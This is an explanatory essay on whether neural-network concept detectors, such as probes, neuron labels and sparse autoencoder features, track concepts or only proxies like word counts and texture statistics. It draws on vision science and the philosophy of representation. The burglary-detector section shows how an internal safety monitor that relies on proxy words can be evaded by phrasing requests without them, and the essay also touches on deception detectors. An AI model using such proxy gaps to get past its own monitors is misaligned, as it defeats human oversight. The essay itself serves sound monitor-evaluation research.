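# Do concept detectors track the concept or only its summary statistics?

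## Concept detectors, summary statistics and metamers

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by computing many intermediate numbers, called *activations*. Some activations rise when the input contains a particular thing, such as a dog or a request for help with a crime, and researchers tend to name the part of the network that produces them after that thing. A *concept detector* is any part of a model, or any classifier that reads the model's activations, whose output people take as a sign of a human concept. Concept detectors are useful in AI safety because a reliable one could run inside a model and flag dangerous requests or deceptive answers as they occur. A detector used this way is called an *internal monitor*.

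A detector's name can be wrong, though. Photographs of dogs nearly always show fur, and harmful requests tend to share a vocabulary, so a detector that responds to fur or to that vocabulary will look like a detector of dogs or of harm on almost any ordinary collection of examples. Fur and the shared vocabulary are *proxies*, properties that accompany the concept in the data at hand without being the concept. Many plausible proxies are *summary statistics*, which are counts, averages or correlations pooled over the whole input that discard where or in what order things occur. Vision scientists faced the same problem decades ago when they tried to work out what people respond to in an image, and several of their methods also apply to concept detectors.

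### How detectors get their names

The simplest detector is a *unit*, a single neuron or channel of the network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, describes when a neuron in a language model would stand for "blue". Its activation should be large at the word "blue" and close to zero elsewhere, and raising or lowering this activation by hand should push the model's output towards or away from blue things. Many neurons fail this test because they respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts.

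To train a *probe*, a researcher first chooses a concept and collects inputs with and without it. The researcher then runs the inputs through the model, records the activations *h* at some layer, and fits a small classifier to tell the two groups apart. The classifier is usually a weighted sum, *s = w·h + b*, where a high score *s* means "concept present". Fitting favors any weights that separate the two groups, whatever difference between the groups they rely on.

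A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that learns, without labels, to rebuild the model's activations from a long list of directions, only a few of which are active at a time. Each direction is a *feature*, and it has no name until a person, or often another language model, describes it based on the inputs that activate it.

*Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) points out that most labelling methods start from the inputs that activate a neuron most. The labelling prompt in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also includes some of the lowest-activating documents, along with a warning that some neurons respond to a few specific words while others respond to whole sentences of a certain class. The warning is sensible, but the documents will often fit both readings. For example, if a feature's strongest examples are all angry product reviews, they probably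 also contain words like "refund" and "terrible".

Checks on the finished labels have the same weakness. In *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), which studies a relative of the sparse autoencoder, a language model was given a feature's label and had to separate ten text snippets that activated the feature strongly from fifteen chosen at random. On average it picked out at least 88% of the strong examples and rejected at least 88% of the others. But random snippets are rarely close to the concept, so the labels "angry review" and "contains the word refund" would both score well. Near misses make a harder comparison. For an image neuron that encodes "carton", *Contrastive Semantic Projection* adds pictures that are similar to the activating ones but don't activate the neuron, and this yields more precise labels.

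*Beyond Top Activations* (2025) argues that showing raters only the strongest examples leaves open whether other inputs that fit the description activate the neuron at all. A detector can also respond to inputs outside the concept. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) examines a concept with little ambiguity, the letter that a token (a word or piece of a word) begins with. Across 36 sparse autoencoders and 26 letters, the feature assigned to a letter roughly coincided with it in only 5% of cases. In the most common case, the feature covered nearly all the letter's tokens, with a median of 97%, but responded to a set 2.7 times as large.

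### Statistics that discard order and place

Word counts are a simple example of a summary statistic. "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" have the same word counts, so a detector that uses only those counts must give both sentences the same score and cannot distinguish who bit whom. It could still be very good at finding news stories about dog attacks, since those stories share a vocabulary.

Images need a little more machinery. A convolutional network, the type behind most of the classic work on image recognition, applies the same filters at every position of the image. The responses of one filter form a *feature map*, a grid of numbers showing how strongly it responded in each place. Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, summarised an image by the way its feature maps rise and fall together. For two maps *i* and *j*, multiply their responses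 at each position and average over all positions:

G_ij = average over positions *k* of (F_ik × F_jk)

The table of all these averages is the *Gram matrix*. (Gatys and colleagues use the sum, which changes only the scale.) Take a toy image with four positions and two feature maps, one that responds to stripes and one that responds to orange:

| Position | Stripes | Orange | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
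| Top left | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Top right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Bottom right | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The average product is G₁₂ = 5/4 = 1.25. Multiplying each map by itself gives the diagonal entries, G₁₁ = (4 + 0 + 1 + 1)/4 = 1.5 and G₂₂ = (1 + 0 + 9 + 0)/4 = 2.5. *Incorporating long-range consistency in CNN-based texture generation* (2016) describes these diagonal terms as the average energy of each map.

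If we shuffle the rows so that the pair (1, 3) sits at the top left, (2, 1) at the top right, (1, 0) at the bottom left and (0, 0) at the bottom right, the products are 3, 2, 0 and 0, and their average is still 1.25. The diagonal entries stay at 1.5 and 2.5. No reordering of the rows can change these numbers, because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. Shuffling only one map can change G₁₂, which drops to 0.75 if the stripe responses stay in their original positions and the orange responses become 0, 1, 0 and 3. So the matrix records that stripes and orange occur in the same places, which is much of what makes a texture, but not where those places are. *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (2026) still describes it as a statistical description that discards spatial information.

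Gatys and colleagues made new images by starting from random noise and adjusting the pixels until the Gram matrices at several layers matched those of an original. These matrices replaced the hand-picked statistics of an earlier texture model by Portilla and Simoncelli. With enough layers, the copies of natural textures were almost indistinguishable from the originals. Copies of ordinary photographs kept small regions intact but lost the overall arrangement. Matching higher layers, where each response depends on a larger patch of the image, preserved larger regions. A Gram matrix therefore discards layout only above a certain size, which depends on the layer. Some information about position can remain even above that size. A yellow box near the bottom left corner of one original kept appearing near the same corner in the copies, which Gatys and colleagues traced to feature maps that respond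 only along the image's borders.

### Inputs that differ and look the same

*Metamers* are inputs that differ physically but that an observer cannot tell apart. The classic examples are in colour vision. In the matching experiment that Brainard and Stockman describe in *Colorimetry*, an observer sees a test light on one half of a split field and a mixture of three primary lights on the other, for instance red at 645 nanometres, green at 526 and blue at 444. The observer adjusts the intensities of the primaries until the halves match. Often this works only if one primary is moved to the test side. People can match any test light in this way, though the two halves may contain quite different wavelengths.

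Two lights look identical when they produce equal responses in all three of the eye's cone types, even if their wavelengths differ. This is possible because a cone's response depends only on how many photons it absorbs, whatever their wavelengths. If a cone absorbs half the green photons that reach it and a quarter of the red ones, then 100 green photons and 200 red ones produce the same response, and we can't tell from that response which arrived. A detector's score is also a single number, so different inputs can produce the same score.

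*MAME* (Kamao, Ono and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to any system, human or artificial. If a system processes different inputs as equivalent, what those inputs have in common is a clue to what the system computes. Researchers now also build such inputs for neural networks by matching activations, and call them model metamers. Some studies count two images as equivalent when they look the same, others when people only put them in the same category.

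The psychologist Béla Julesz noticed that people see some pairs of textures as different at once but need careful scrutiny to tell others apart. In 1962 he asked whether image statistics could predict which pairs people tell apart at once. In *Textures as Probes of Visual Processing*, Victor, Conte and Chubb (2017) call a statistic *first-order* if it comes from examining one point at a time, like the fraction of pixels with a given shade of grey. A *second-order* statistic needs two points, like the average product of the brightness at pairs of points a fixed distance apart. About a decade after his 1962 work, Julesz and his co-workers proposed the *Julesz conjecture*, that people cannot effortlessly tell two textures apart if their first- and second-order statistics agree.

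Julesz's idea was false, and he had abandoned it by the time of *A Theory of Preattentive Texture Discrimination Based on First-Order Statistics of Textons* (1981). One of his counterexamples has the same second-order statistics on both sides, yet the boundary is obvious at a glance because the small line drawings on one side have more line ends. He also found that viewers could fail to see a difference between areas whose second-order statistics differ. In one such picture, he repeated a small random pattern at regular intervals and filled the gaps with random dots. If the picture is shifted by one interval, 62.5% of the dots in this area land on a dot of their own colour, against 50% in the purely random area beside it. Julesz concluded that people respond at a glance to the density of a few local features, which he called *textons*: colours, elongated blobs and the ends of those blobs.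 Victor and colleagues think part of the original idea survives, because vision does extract particular image statistics by local processing, with different kinds extracted at different stages.

The most famous counterexample uses two textures of black and white dots, each with a random top row and left column. The remaining dots are filled in so that every two-by-two block contains an even number of black dots in one texture and an odd number in the other. The two look plainly different, and Julesz and co-workers had shown that they share even their third-order statistics, which involve three points at a time. But Yellott (1993) pointed out in *Implications of triple correlation uniqueness for texture statistics and the Julesz conjecture* that the textures share those statistics only on average, over infinitely many images. The particular images that people looked at differed in their third-order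 statistics and even in their second-order statistics, a flaw that matters for anyone building a test of this kind.

Yellott fixed this by constructing pairs of images that have exactly equal second-order statistics but still look different, so the conjecture does fail. An earlier attempt by Gagalowicz had matched the statistics to within about 2%. Yellott also proved that two finite images with identical third-order statistics are the same image, up to a shift in position, so matching at third order leaves no different images to compare. Victor and colleagues would reply that a texture should be defined as a whole collection of images, and that the statistics to match are therefore averages over the collection. That seems reasonable for a theory of texture, but a detector receives one input at a time, so a test of it has to match the statistics of those individual inputs.

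### What the test has to establish

We can test a concept detector with pairs of inputs that agree on a chosen set of summary statistics but differ in whether they contain the concept. If the detector's output stays the same within many such pairs, it is not tracking the concept on those inputs, and the statistics may account for everything it does there. If the output changes, the detector responds to something beyond the chosen statistics, which could be the concept or a proxy that those statistics leave out.

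A simpler way to evaluate a detector is to measure how often it is right, and two measures are standard. The *false positive rate* is the share of inputs without the concept that the detector flags. *AUROC* is the chance that a random input with the concept scores above a random input without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose two harmful requests score 0.9 and 0.6, and two harmless ones score 0.7 and 0.1. The harmful request scores higher in three of the four pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. If the detector flags scores above 0.5, it catches both harmful requests but also flags one of the two harmless ones, a false positive rate of 50%. Raising the threshold to 0.8 reduces the false positive rate to zero, but the detector then misses one harmful request.

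Researchers usually compute these figures on *familiar* test data, meaning new inputs drawn from the same source as the detector's training data. In such data the proxy accompanies the concept about as often as it did in training. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, describes a collection of short biographies of surgeons and nurses in which 85% of the surgeons are men and 91% of the nurses are women. With equal numbers of surgeons and nurses, a detector that responded only to gender would identify the occupation correctly 88% of the time.

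A perfect AUROC does not rule out the proxy either. Let T be 1 for a surgeon and 0 for a nurse, and let N be 1 for a man and 0 for a woman. Klein compares a detector whose score is T with one whose score is T + αN, where α lies between 0 and 1. If α is 0.5, the second detector gives male surgeons 1.5, female surgeons 1, male nurses 0.5 and female nurses 0. Both detectors score every surgeon above every nurse, so both have an AUROC of 1, even though only the second depends on gender.

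Real probes behave much like this. Klein trained many probes on biographies in which gender and occupation agreed 90% of the time, then rewrote test biographies so that only the subject's gender changed. On one language model, 65 of the 70 standard probes were statistically tied with the best, whose AUROC was 0.998. Among those 65, the rewrite shifted the score by 9% to 42% of the average gap between surgeons' and nurses' scores. Small differences in AUROC did not help identify the better probes, because across Klein's datasets higher AUROC sometimes went with more sensitivity to the proxy and sometimes with less.

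Klein's rewrites change the proxy while holding the concept fixed. Tests that change the concept while holding the statistics fixed are also necessary. On restaurant reviews, all the probes that performed close to the best gave roughly the full response when an edit reversed the reviewer's opinion of the service, but some also moved most of the way to the other class when only the opinion of the food changed.

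An image network's accuracy on ordinary photographs may depend little on layout. Gatys and colleagues trained a linear classifier on only the Gram matrix of a late layer and tested it on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The correct label was among the classifier's top five guesses 87.7% of the time, compared with 88.6% for the full network. Responses in that layer depend on large patches of the image, so the matrix may still contain a good deal of information about shape. Even so, a gap of 0.9 percentage points is almost no help in judging whether the full network uses an image's overall arrangement.

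*Shifted* test data come from a source where the features that usually accompany the concept have changed. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, replaced the texture of each ImageNet photograph with that of a randomly chosen painting. The accuracy of a standard network, again counting five guesses, fell from 92.9% on the original photographs to 16.4% on the altered ones. The altered images were still recognisable in principle, since the same type of network reached 79.0% after training on them. Some of the fall may reflect unfamiliarity, because networks of this kind perform badly when the appearance of their inputs changes greatly in any way.

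High accuracy on shifted data can mislead too. Klein also scored the probes on only the inputs where concept and proxy disagree, which in the biographies are female surgeons and male nurses. A detector that simply gave women higher scores than men would be perfectly accurate on these inputs, so Klein treats this evaluation only as a stress test.

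## Writing down what would count as tracking the concept

A detector that follows a proxy scores well on ordinary test data, and one that follows the proxy in reverse scores well on data in which concept and proxy always disagree. To distinguish both from a detector that follows the concept, we need one test that includes all four combinations of concept and proxy being present or absent. We also need to decide what each result would mean before we see it.

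### Four kinds of input

Suppose a company wants to detect requests for help with burglary. The word "burglary" is too loose to serve as a definition, because it also covers crime novels and questions about home security. So the company writes down a more precise one: a positive example is a message whose sender wants help getting into a building without permission. Two people who apply this definition to the same messages should mostly agree on which are positive. Some concepts are harder to label reliably. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples of AI behaviour that they can confidently label as strategic deception.

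Next the company lists likely proxies. Burglary requests tend to contain words like "lock", "alarm" and "crowbar", and they are usually short questions that begin with "how do I". Any of these properties could explain the detector's success, so each needs its own test. The table shows the vocabulary test, what each hypothesis predicts, and how often an invented detector fires.

| Example message | Burglary request? | Burglary words? | Prediction if it tracks the request | Prediction if it tracks the words | Firing rate |
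|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The owners are away. How do I force the lock with a crowbar?" | Yes | Yes | Fires | Fires | 96% |
| "Which window locks can withstand a crowbar?" | No | Yes | Silent | Fires | 90% |
| "My neighbours are away. How can I get in without anyone noticing?" | Yes | No | Fires | Silent | 8% |
| "How long should I boil an egg?" | No | No | Silent | Silent | 3% |

If ordinary data contain only messages like the first and last, in equal numbers, the detector catches 96% of the burglary requests and correctly ignores 97% of the other messages, so its accuracy is 96.5%.

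To find the effect of the request itself, we compare messages with the same kind of vocabulary. Among messages with burglary words, a request raises the firing rate from 90% to 96%, or 6 percentage points. Among messages without them, it raises the rate from 3% to 8%, or 5 points. The average effect of the concept is therefore 5.5 points. The words raise the rate from 8% to 96% when there is a request and from 3% to 90% when there isn't, so their average effect is (88 + 87)/2 = 87.5 points. The detector responds mainly to burglary words and only slightly to burglary requests.

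A detector that tracks the proxy fires on the proxy alone and misses the concept when the proxy is absent. A detector can also have just one of these faults. One that fires only when both the request and the words are present never fires on the words alone, but it misses requests made without them. One that fires when either is present catches every request but also fires on the words alone. For both of these detectors, the concept and the proxy each have an average effect of 50 points. Because the averages don't distinguish the two faults, it is worth also reporting the firing rate for each of the four combinations of request and words.

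People who write burglary requests without the usual words may also make them vaguer, and a low firing rate could be due to that vagueness. The firing rate also depends on the threshold. If most of the requests without the usual words score just below it, the detector is more sensitive to the concept than the 8% rate suggests. Comparing the scores themselves would show this.

We write the predictions down first because we could otherwise rescue almost any detector by widening the concept until it includes the mistakes. Someone who sees the 90%, for example, might reply that the detector was for "burglary-related topics" all along, which would make the homeowner's question a correct detection. Philosophers have worked on a version of this problem for decades, and they often use a frog as the example.

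### The frog's fly detector

In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959) recorded from single fibres of a frog's optic nerve while they moved objects in front of its eye. One group of fibres responded when a small, sharp-edged object darker than the background moved into view. They then waved a colour photograph of flowers and grass in front of the eye and got no response. When they used a magnet to move a fly-sized object across the photograph, the fibres responded strongly. When they fixed the object to the photograph and moved both together, the response disappeared. So in this test the fibres responded to the object's motion relative to the background, and neither its presence nor its motion was enough without that.

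The frog's behaviour shows both failures from the burglary example. It leaps at any small object that moves like an insect or a worm, and it will starve surrounded by food that doesn't move. So it is unclear whether the "fly detector" represents flies, food, or small dark moving things.

If a state represents whatever causes it, and both flies and pellets cause the frog's state, then the state represents "fly or pellet" and the frog is right to snap at a pellet. No state could ever misrepresent anything, because whatever caused it would be part of what it represents. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the *disjunction problem*. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, apply it to neural networks and conclude that correlation between an internal state and something in the world cannot settle what the state represents. Even when there is a real fly, the light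 it reflects and the image on the retina also cause the state, and correlation gives no reason to prefer the fly.

Many philosophers have tried to solve the problem by appealing to biological function, roughly what evolution selected a mechanism to do. A mechanism can fail at its function, so this approach allows for error. Fodor objected that if flies and small dark moving things always went together where frogs evolved, snapping at one was as useful as snapping at the other. The usual reply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, is that selection depends on causes. Hearts both pump and thump, but only the pumping helped our ancestors survive, so only the pumping is a function. This doesn't settle the frog's case, because frogs got fed by responding to small dark moving things, so the prey's appearance and its food value both helped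 cause the selection.

Fred Dretske proposed that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. He recognized a problem with this in certain ocean bacteria, whose tiny internal magnets guide them down to oxygen-free mud. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up to water where the oxygen kills them. The bacteria have made an error if the magnets' function is to indicate where there is no oxygen, but not if it is to indicate magnetic north. Dretske responded by requiring that a creature be able to learn any number of new ways to detect the same thing, so that no fixed list of cues could be what it represents. This seems too strict as a theory of representation, since it excludes innate perception, and Dretske later dropped it as a general requirement, but it works better as practical advice. A burglary detector that still fires after we remove each proxy on our list is more convincing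 than one that depends on a single set of words, though it may rely on a proxy we haven't thought of.

Ruth Millikan looks at the system that uses the representation. The frog's prey-catching system did its job only when there was food where the frog snapped, so for Millikan the state represents frog food. Karen Neander looks instead at the system that produces the representation. The frog's visual system isn't sensitive to nutritional value, and evolution can't have selected it for a sensitivity it never had, so for Neander the state represents something small, dark and moving. The frog can still make errors on this view, as when a frog with a damaged thalamus tries to catch something as large as an experimenter's hand.

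Paul Pietroski invented a harder case for Millikan. Creatures called kimu enjoy the sight of red, so they climb a hill each morning to see it, and this happens to keep them away from the predators in the valley. Millikan accepts that their response to red represents fewer predators in that direction. But if someone planted a red flag among the predators, the kimu would walk toward it. Pietroski thinks it is more natural to say that the kimu like red and know nothing about predators.

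Millikan and Neander disagree about which of the frog's actions are mistakes, even if they agree on everything it will do, so no further experiment on pellets will settle the question. Daniel Dennett considers this indeterminacy harmless, as does David Papineau for creatures without distinct beliefs and desires.

With a concept detector, we can answer the two questions separately. The company's written definition settles what counts as a mistake, so flagging the homeowner is an error even if nothing in training penalised it. What the detector responds to is a question of fact, and the four firing rates are evidence about it. In what follows, a detector *tracks* a concept to the extent that its output changes with the concept while the likely proxies stay fixed, and stays the same when only the proxies change.

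### Criteria for neural networks

A detector may also come with a claim about the network it reads, for example that the network represents burglary. Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* proposes three criteria for such claims. The activations must carry information about the property, the network must use this information to perform its task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property. For example, if a language model judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, one explanation is that it mistook "waltzes" for a verb. That explanation requires an internal state that can represent a word as a verb when it isn't one.

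For the information criterion, Harding looks for a probe that predicts the property on inputs it wasn't trained on. The information that activations *h* carry about a property *Z* is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where H(Z) is our uncertainty about the property and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the activations. The expected prediction loss of a probe cannot be lower than H(Z | h), so a good probe guarantees a minimum amount of information. If half the messages are burglary requests, H(Z) is 1 bit, and a probe with an expected loss of 0.2 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits.

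Activations may contain information that doesn't affect anything else in the network. To test whether the network uses information about a property, Harding would alter the activations so that every plausible probe for that property becomes less certain, leave them otherwise unchanged, and check whether the network's output gets worse. Changing nothing else is hard because the same activations carry information about many properties. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) cites Harding's argument that one method of erasing information, iterative null space projection, fails to distinguish the intended property from a confounding one.

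Ordinary data make this confusion unavoidable. If we label the first and last kinds of message in the table for "burglary request" and then for "burglary words", we get the same labels both times. A probe trained on one set is therefore also a probe for the other, and any effect of erasing it is equally good evidence for both interpretations. Evaluating a probe by Harding's criteria therefore requires the mismatched messages, just as evaluating it by accuracy does. In Harding's account, an activation is incorrect if it leads the rest of the network to treat an input as having a property it lacks. For example, an activation would be incorrect if it led the network to process the homeowner's question as a burglary request and so refuse it.

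*Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects misrepresentation as a criterion. It also objects that Harding ties representation to a particular task, which makes claims about what a network represents much less general. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats the possibility of error as something a good theory of content should allow for, not as something that determines content. For a monitor, the possibility of error is hard to leave out, because users worry about false alarms and misses. They care less about whether the network uses the information that a probe reads. A probe that gave the right answer for all four kinds of message would be a good monitor even if the network ignored that information.

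*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) sets out four requirements, all matters of degree, for calling an internal state of a language model a belief. Probes that read the state should be *accurate* on questions where we expect the model to be right. The probe's answers should be *coherent*, so that rephrasing a sentence doesn't change them and negating it reverses them. The method of reading the state should be *uniform*, working across subjects from geography to arithmetic. The model should also *use* the state in producing its output.

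Accuracy alone is a weak test because the test sentences have to be settled facts, which share properties besides truth, such as being easy to verify online. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier tested published probes whose data included sentences like "Paris is the capital of France" but no negated ones. On a set of common facts, adding negations reduced accuracy from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. We can test coherence without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a model shouldn't believe both that it is and that it isn't. However, "most Westerners believe this" can be about as coherent as "this is true", so a coherent probe may still be tracking popular opinion.

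### If the concept and the proxy never part

One could object that it makes no practical difference which detector we have. If every burglary request contains burglary words and no other message does, the two detectors flag the same messages.

For some pairs of properties, the objection is correct. Every figure with three straight sides has three angles, so no drawing could distinguish a detector of one property from a detector of the other. On some views described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, properties with the same causal powers are the same property. Hearts and kidneys, however, can be told apart even if every animal that has one also has the other. A device that responds to heartbeats is detecting hearts, and it would stop responding if the heart stopped while the kidneys were still there. Burglary requests and burglary words can also be told apart, because we can write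 a message that has one without the other.

The objection still has some force in practice. If the words and the concept always occur together while the detector is in use, its users lose nothing by relying on the words. But this is difficult to know in advance. If none of 1,000 randomly chosen messages is a mismatch, the true share of mismatches could still be about 0.3% (the 95% upper limit), and that limit applies to future messages only if they come from the same source. Such a regularity can also end. In Dretske's example, a ringing doorbell indicates a visitor until people start making doorbells out of nuts and squirrels begin to ring them.

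Overall accuracy would barely change. The invented detector correctly classifies 10% of messages with only the words and 8% of those with only the request. If 1% of all messages were mismatches, split evenly between the two kinds, its accuracy would fall from 96.5% to 95.6%. But a burglar can avoid the words every time, and would then have a 92% chance of getting past the detector.

Sometimes nobody can fill all four cells. We can separate "true" from "believed by most people" by using true statements that most people get wrong. But to separate "true" from "accepted by scientists", we would need truths that scientists don't accept, and we have no reliable way to label those. Even if a detector passes every test we can run, we can then only call it a detector of "true and accepted by scientists".

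### Concepts that are mostly texture

In the examples so far, the summary statistics have been a proxy for something else, but for gravel they are much of the concept. A texture copy of a gravel photograph, made by matching Gram matrices as Gatys and colleagues did, should also look like gravel, because gravel is still gravel when its stones are rearranged. The cell for "gravel statistics without the look of gravel" is then nearly empty, and a detector that relies on those statistics isn't making a mistake.

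Similarly, a texture copy of a photograph of a dog may contain patches of fur but no dog, so a fur detector should fire on it and a dog detector should not. The texture statistics are a large part of what "fur" means, but they are only a proxy for "dog".

Summary statistics don't quite capture the whole concept of gravel. Wallpaper with a gravel print has the right statistics but no stones, and boulders seen from far away can look like gravel seen from nearby. Whoever names the detector has to decide whether it is for actual gravel or for anything that looks like gravel. Even a detector for the look of gravel can rely on a proxy, such as grey colour or the presence of a driveway. We could test for this with images of red gravel in a bowl and of a smooth asphalt driveway.

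Some concepts in text work the same way. If we shuffle the words of a French sentence, it is still recognisably French, so word counts are a legitimate basis for detecting French.

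## Matching statistics for human observers

A *statistic-matched input* shares chosen summary statistics with an example of a concept but does not contain the concept. One such input is a texture copy of a dog photograph, which has patches of fur but no dog. Vision scientists have shown people images like this for more than twenty years, and small choices, such as which image to show alongside the copy, have changed their conclusions.

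### The Portilla and Simoncelli texture model

Much of this work relies on a texture model that Javier Portilla and Eero Simoncelli published in 2000. The model starts with filters that each respond to edges or stripes of one orientation and width, much as cells do in V1, the first area of the visual cortex. A common version has four orientations and four widths, so it turns an image into 16 maps. At each position, a map holds the filter's response, which depends on exactly how light and dark line up with the filter. It also holds the response's *strength*, which is high near any stripe of the filter's orientation and width.

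The model then averages products of these numbers over the image, along with a few simpler statistics.

| Statistic | What it captures |
|---|---|
| Spread and asymmetry of brightness, at several levels of blur | Contrast, and whether there are a few very bright or very dark spots |
| A map multiplied by a shifted copy of itself | Repetition, as in brickwork |
| Strengths of two orientations at the same position | Corners and junctions |
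| Strengths at two neighbouring widths at the same position | Sharp edges, which excite filters of several widths at once |
| Alignment of light and dark between neighbouring widths | Whether a contour is a line or an edge, and gradual shading |

The shifted copies preserve some information that a Gram matrix of the same maps would lose. Suppose a filter's strengths at four positions in a row are 2, 0, 2 and 0. If we multiply each strength by the one two positions along, wrapping around at the end of the row, the average product is (4 + 0 + 4 + 0)/4 = 2. If the strengths are 2, 2, 0 and 0 instead, the average is 0. The Gram entry for this map multiplies each strength by itself, so it is 2 in both cases. However, the shifts only go up to about three positions in each direction, so the model captures little about arrangement over long distances.

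To make a copy, a computer adjusts random noise until these statistics match the original's, as Gatys and colleagues did with Gram matrices. Starting from different noise produces a different copy, so one photograph can have an unlimited number of copies with nearly the same statistics.

If the original shows a single object, the copy usually isn't recognisable. In *Smooth versus Textured Surfaces*, people performed at chance at identifying objects from copies that matched the originals on all the model's statistics. They must therefore use something other than those statistics to recognise the originals.

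### Larger regions away from the point of gaze

One average over the whole image is a poor model of human vision, because we see much more detail where we are looking than elsewhere. *Metamers of the ventral stream* (Freeman and Simoncelli, 2010) instead averages the products within many overlapping regions, which are tiny near the point of gaze and grow in proportion to their distance from it. The ratio of a region's diameter to that distance is the *scaling*, *s*. If *s* is 0.5, a region centred 10 degrees from the point of gaze is 5 degrees across.

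In the full study, published in 2011, four observers looked at the centre of the screen while two different copies of the same photograph appeared for a fifth of a second each. One copy then appeared again, and the observer had to say which it was. The copies shared all the model's averages at a given scaling, so an observer whose visual system kept only those averages could do no better than guess, and would be right half the time.

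Freeman and Simoncelli wanted to find the largest scaling at which the copies remained indistinguishable, which they called the *critical scaling*, *s₀*. They assumed that the observer compares the two images using regions of fixed scaling *s₀*, and derived an approximate formula for the size of the difference that the observer can detect:

d² = α(1 − s₀²/s²) if s is greater than s₀, and 0 otherwise

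Here α measures how well the observer does overall. If *s* is twice *s₀*, d² is 0.75α. If *s* is below *s₀*, d² is zero however large α is. The fitted critical scaling averaged 0.48 and varied little between observers. Objects far from the centre of these copies could be unrecognisable to anyone looking straight at them.

In monkeys, the region of the image that a visual cell responds to also grows with distance from the point of gaze. Across ten combined sets of recordings, the ratio of the region's size to that distance was 0.21 for cells in V1, 0.46 for the next area, V2, and 0.84 for a later area, V4. The critical scaling of 0.48 is closest to V2's ratio. When Freeman and Simoncelli matched only the strength of each filter's response, which is roughly what V1 cells signal, the critical scaling fell to 0.26, close to V1's ratio. They concluded that V2 is where the visual system loses the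 information missing from the copies.

Two further experiments support the view that the information is lost, not just hard to notice. Showing the images for twice as long, or pointing observers to the area that differed most, generally increased α but didn't detectably change *s₀*. The match with V2 is weaker evidence about individual cells because, as Freeman and Simoncelli acknowledged, V2 could lose this information without any single cell there computing these particular correlations.

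### Comparing a copy with the original

The observers in that study never saw the original photographs. Wallis, Funke and colleagues (2019) point out in *Image content is more important than Bouma’s Law for scene metamers* that two patches of random noise are hard to tell apart, but either is easy to tell from a photograph. So people can confuse two copies even if neither looks like the original.

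Wallis and colleagues showed eight observers, including two of the authors, three images in a row, two of them identical, and asked for the odd one out. Guessing would be right a third of the time. When comparing an original with a copy, every observer did well above chance at a scaling of 0.5, the value at which people had distinguished Freeman and Simoncelli's copies at about chance.

Critical scaling also depended on what was in the photograph. Ten of the 20 photographs contained mostly texture, such as grass, gravel or fur, and their average critical scaling was 0.36. The other ten contained more buildings, faces, lettering and borders between objects, and their average was 0.22. The 95% interval for the difference was 0.06 to 0.22. The lower average is an extrapolation, because the smallest scaling at which the team could make copies was 0.25, which took about 35 hours per image.

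If the visual system averages over the same regions for every image, those regions must be small enough that observers can't distinguish any photograph from its copy. Observers could easily distinguish two of the photographs from their copies even at a scale factor of 0.25. Wallis and colleagues concluded that the regions would need to be at least as small as the receptive fields of V1 cells, which leaves little reason to connect the appearance of scenes with V2.

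The researchers had sorted the photographs partly by how difficult they were in a pilot experiment, which could have exaggerated the difference, so they ran another experiment on photographs not selected this way. Four observers compared an original with a version in which a circular patch, centred 6 degrees from the point of gaze, had been replaced by a texture copy of itself. Performance stayed close to chance in areas of texture, even when the patch had a radius of nearly 5 degrees and almost reached the point of gaze. Observers readily noticed the three largest of the four patch sizes in areas with objects or borders.

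This is difficult to reconcile with a visual system that represents everything outside the point of gaze as texture. Such a system would treat brickwork and a street sign alike, and people wouldn't notice if either were scrambled. The Portilla and Simoncelli statistics may be the wrong ones. Wallis and colleagues tried statistics from an image network instead and found a similar difference between the two kinds of photograph, though they can't rule out a better set. They suggest that the visual system first groups parts of the image into objects and surfaces. In support of this, they found that photographs with more junctions between contours tended to have lower critical scalings (correlations of −0.54 and −0.63 for two types of junction), but they thought of this test only after seeing the results.

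In *Foveated metamers of the early visual system*, Broderick, Rufo and colleagues (2026) examined why the choice of comparison matters so much. They used two simpler models. One matched only average brightness, and the other also matched the strengths of the filter responses (*spectral energy*). For the energy model, the critical scaling of eight observers averaged 0.065 when they compared a copy with the original and 0.252 when they compared two copies. For the brightness model, it was 0.017 when a copy was compared with the original. One author found pairs of brightness copies nearly impossible to distinguish at any scaling.

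They attribute this to biased sampling. A photograph has a huge number of possible copies with the same statistics, but the ones that start as random noise end up looking alike. When they started from other photographs instead, to get more varied copies, the critical scaling for comparing two copies fell from 0.252 to 0.114, while the value for comparing a copy with the original barely changed. Only one observer, again an author, did this part, so the exact numbers may not hold for other people.

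Broderick and colleagues disagree with Wallis and colleagues about the effect of image content. With the energy model, a photograph of a llama, much of it soft and cloud-like, was hard to distinguish from its copies even when the regions were very large, while a photograph of New York, full of sharp edges, was easy. But the critical scaling was similar for most photographs, and a theory about when images become indistinguishable doesn't predict how easy they are to distinguish above that point. This is a fair defence of the simpler models. However, Wallis and colleagues found a difference in the critical scaling itself. They used a different set of statistics, so both results could be correct.

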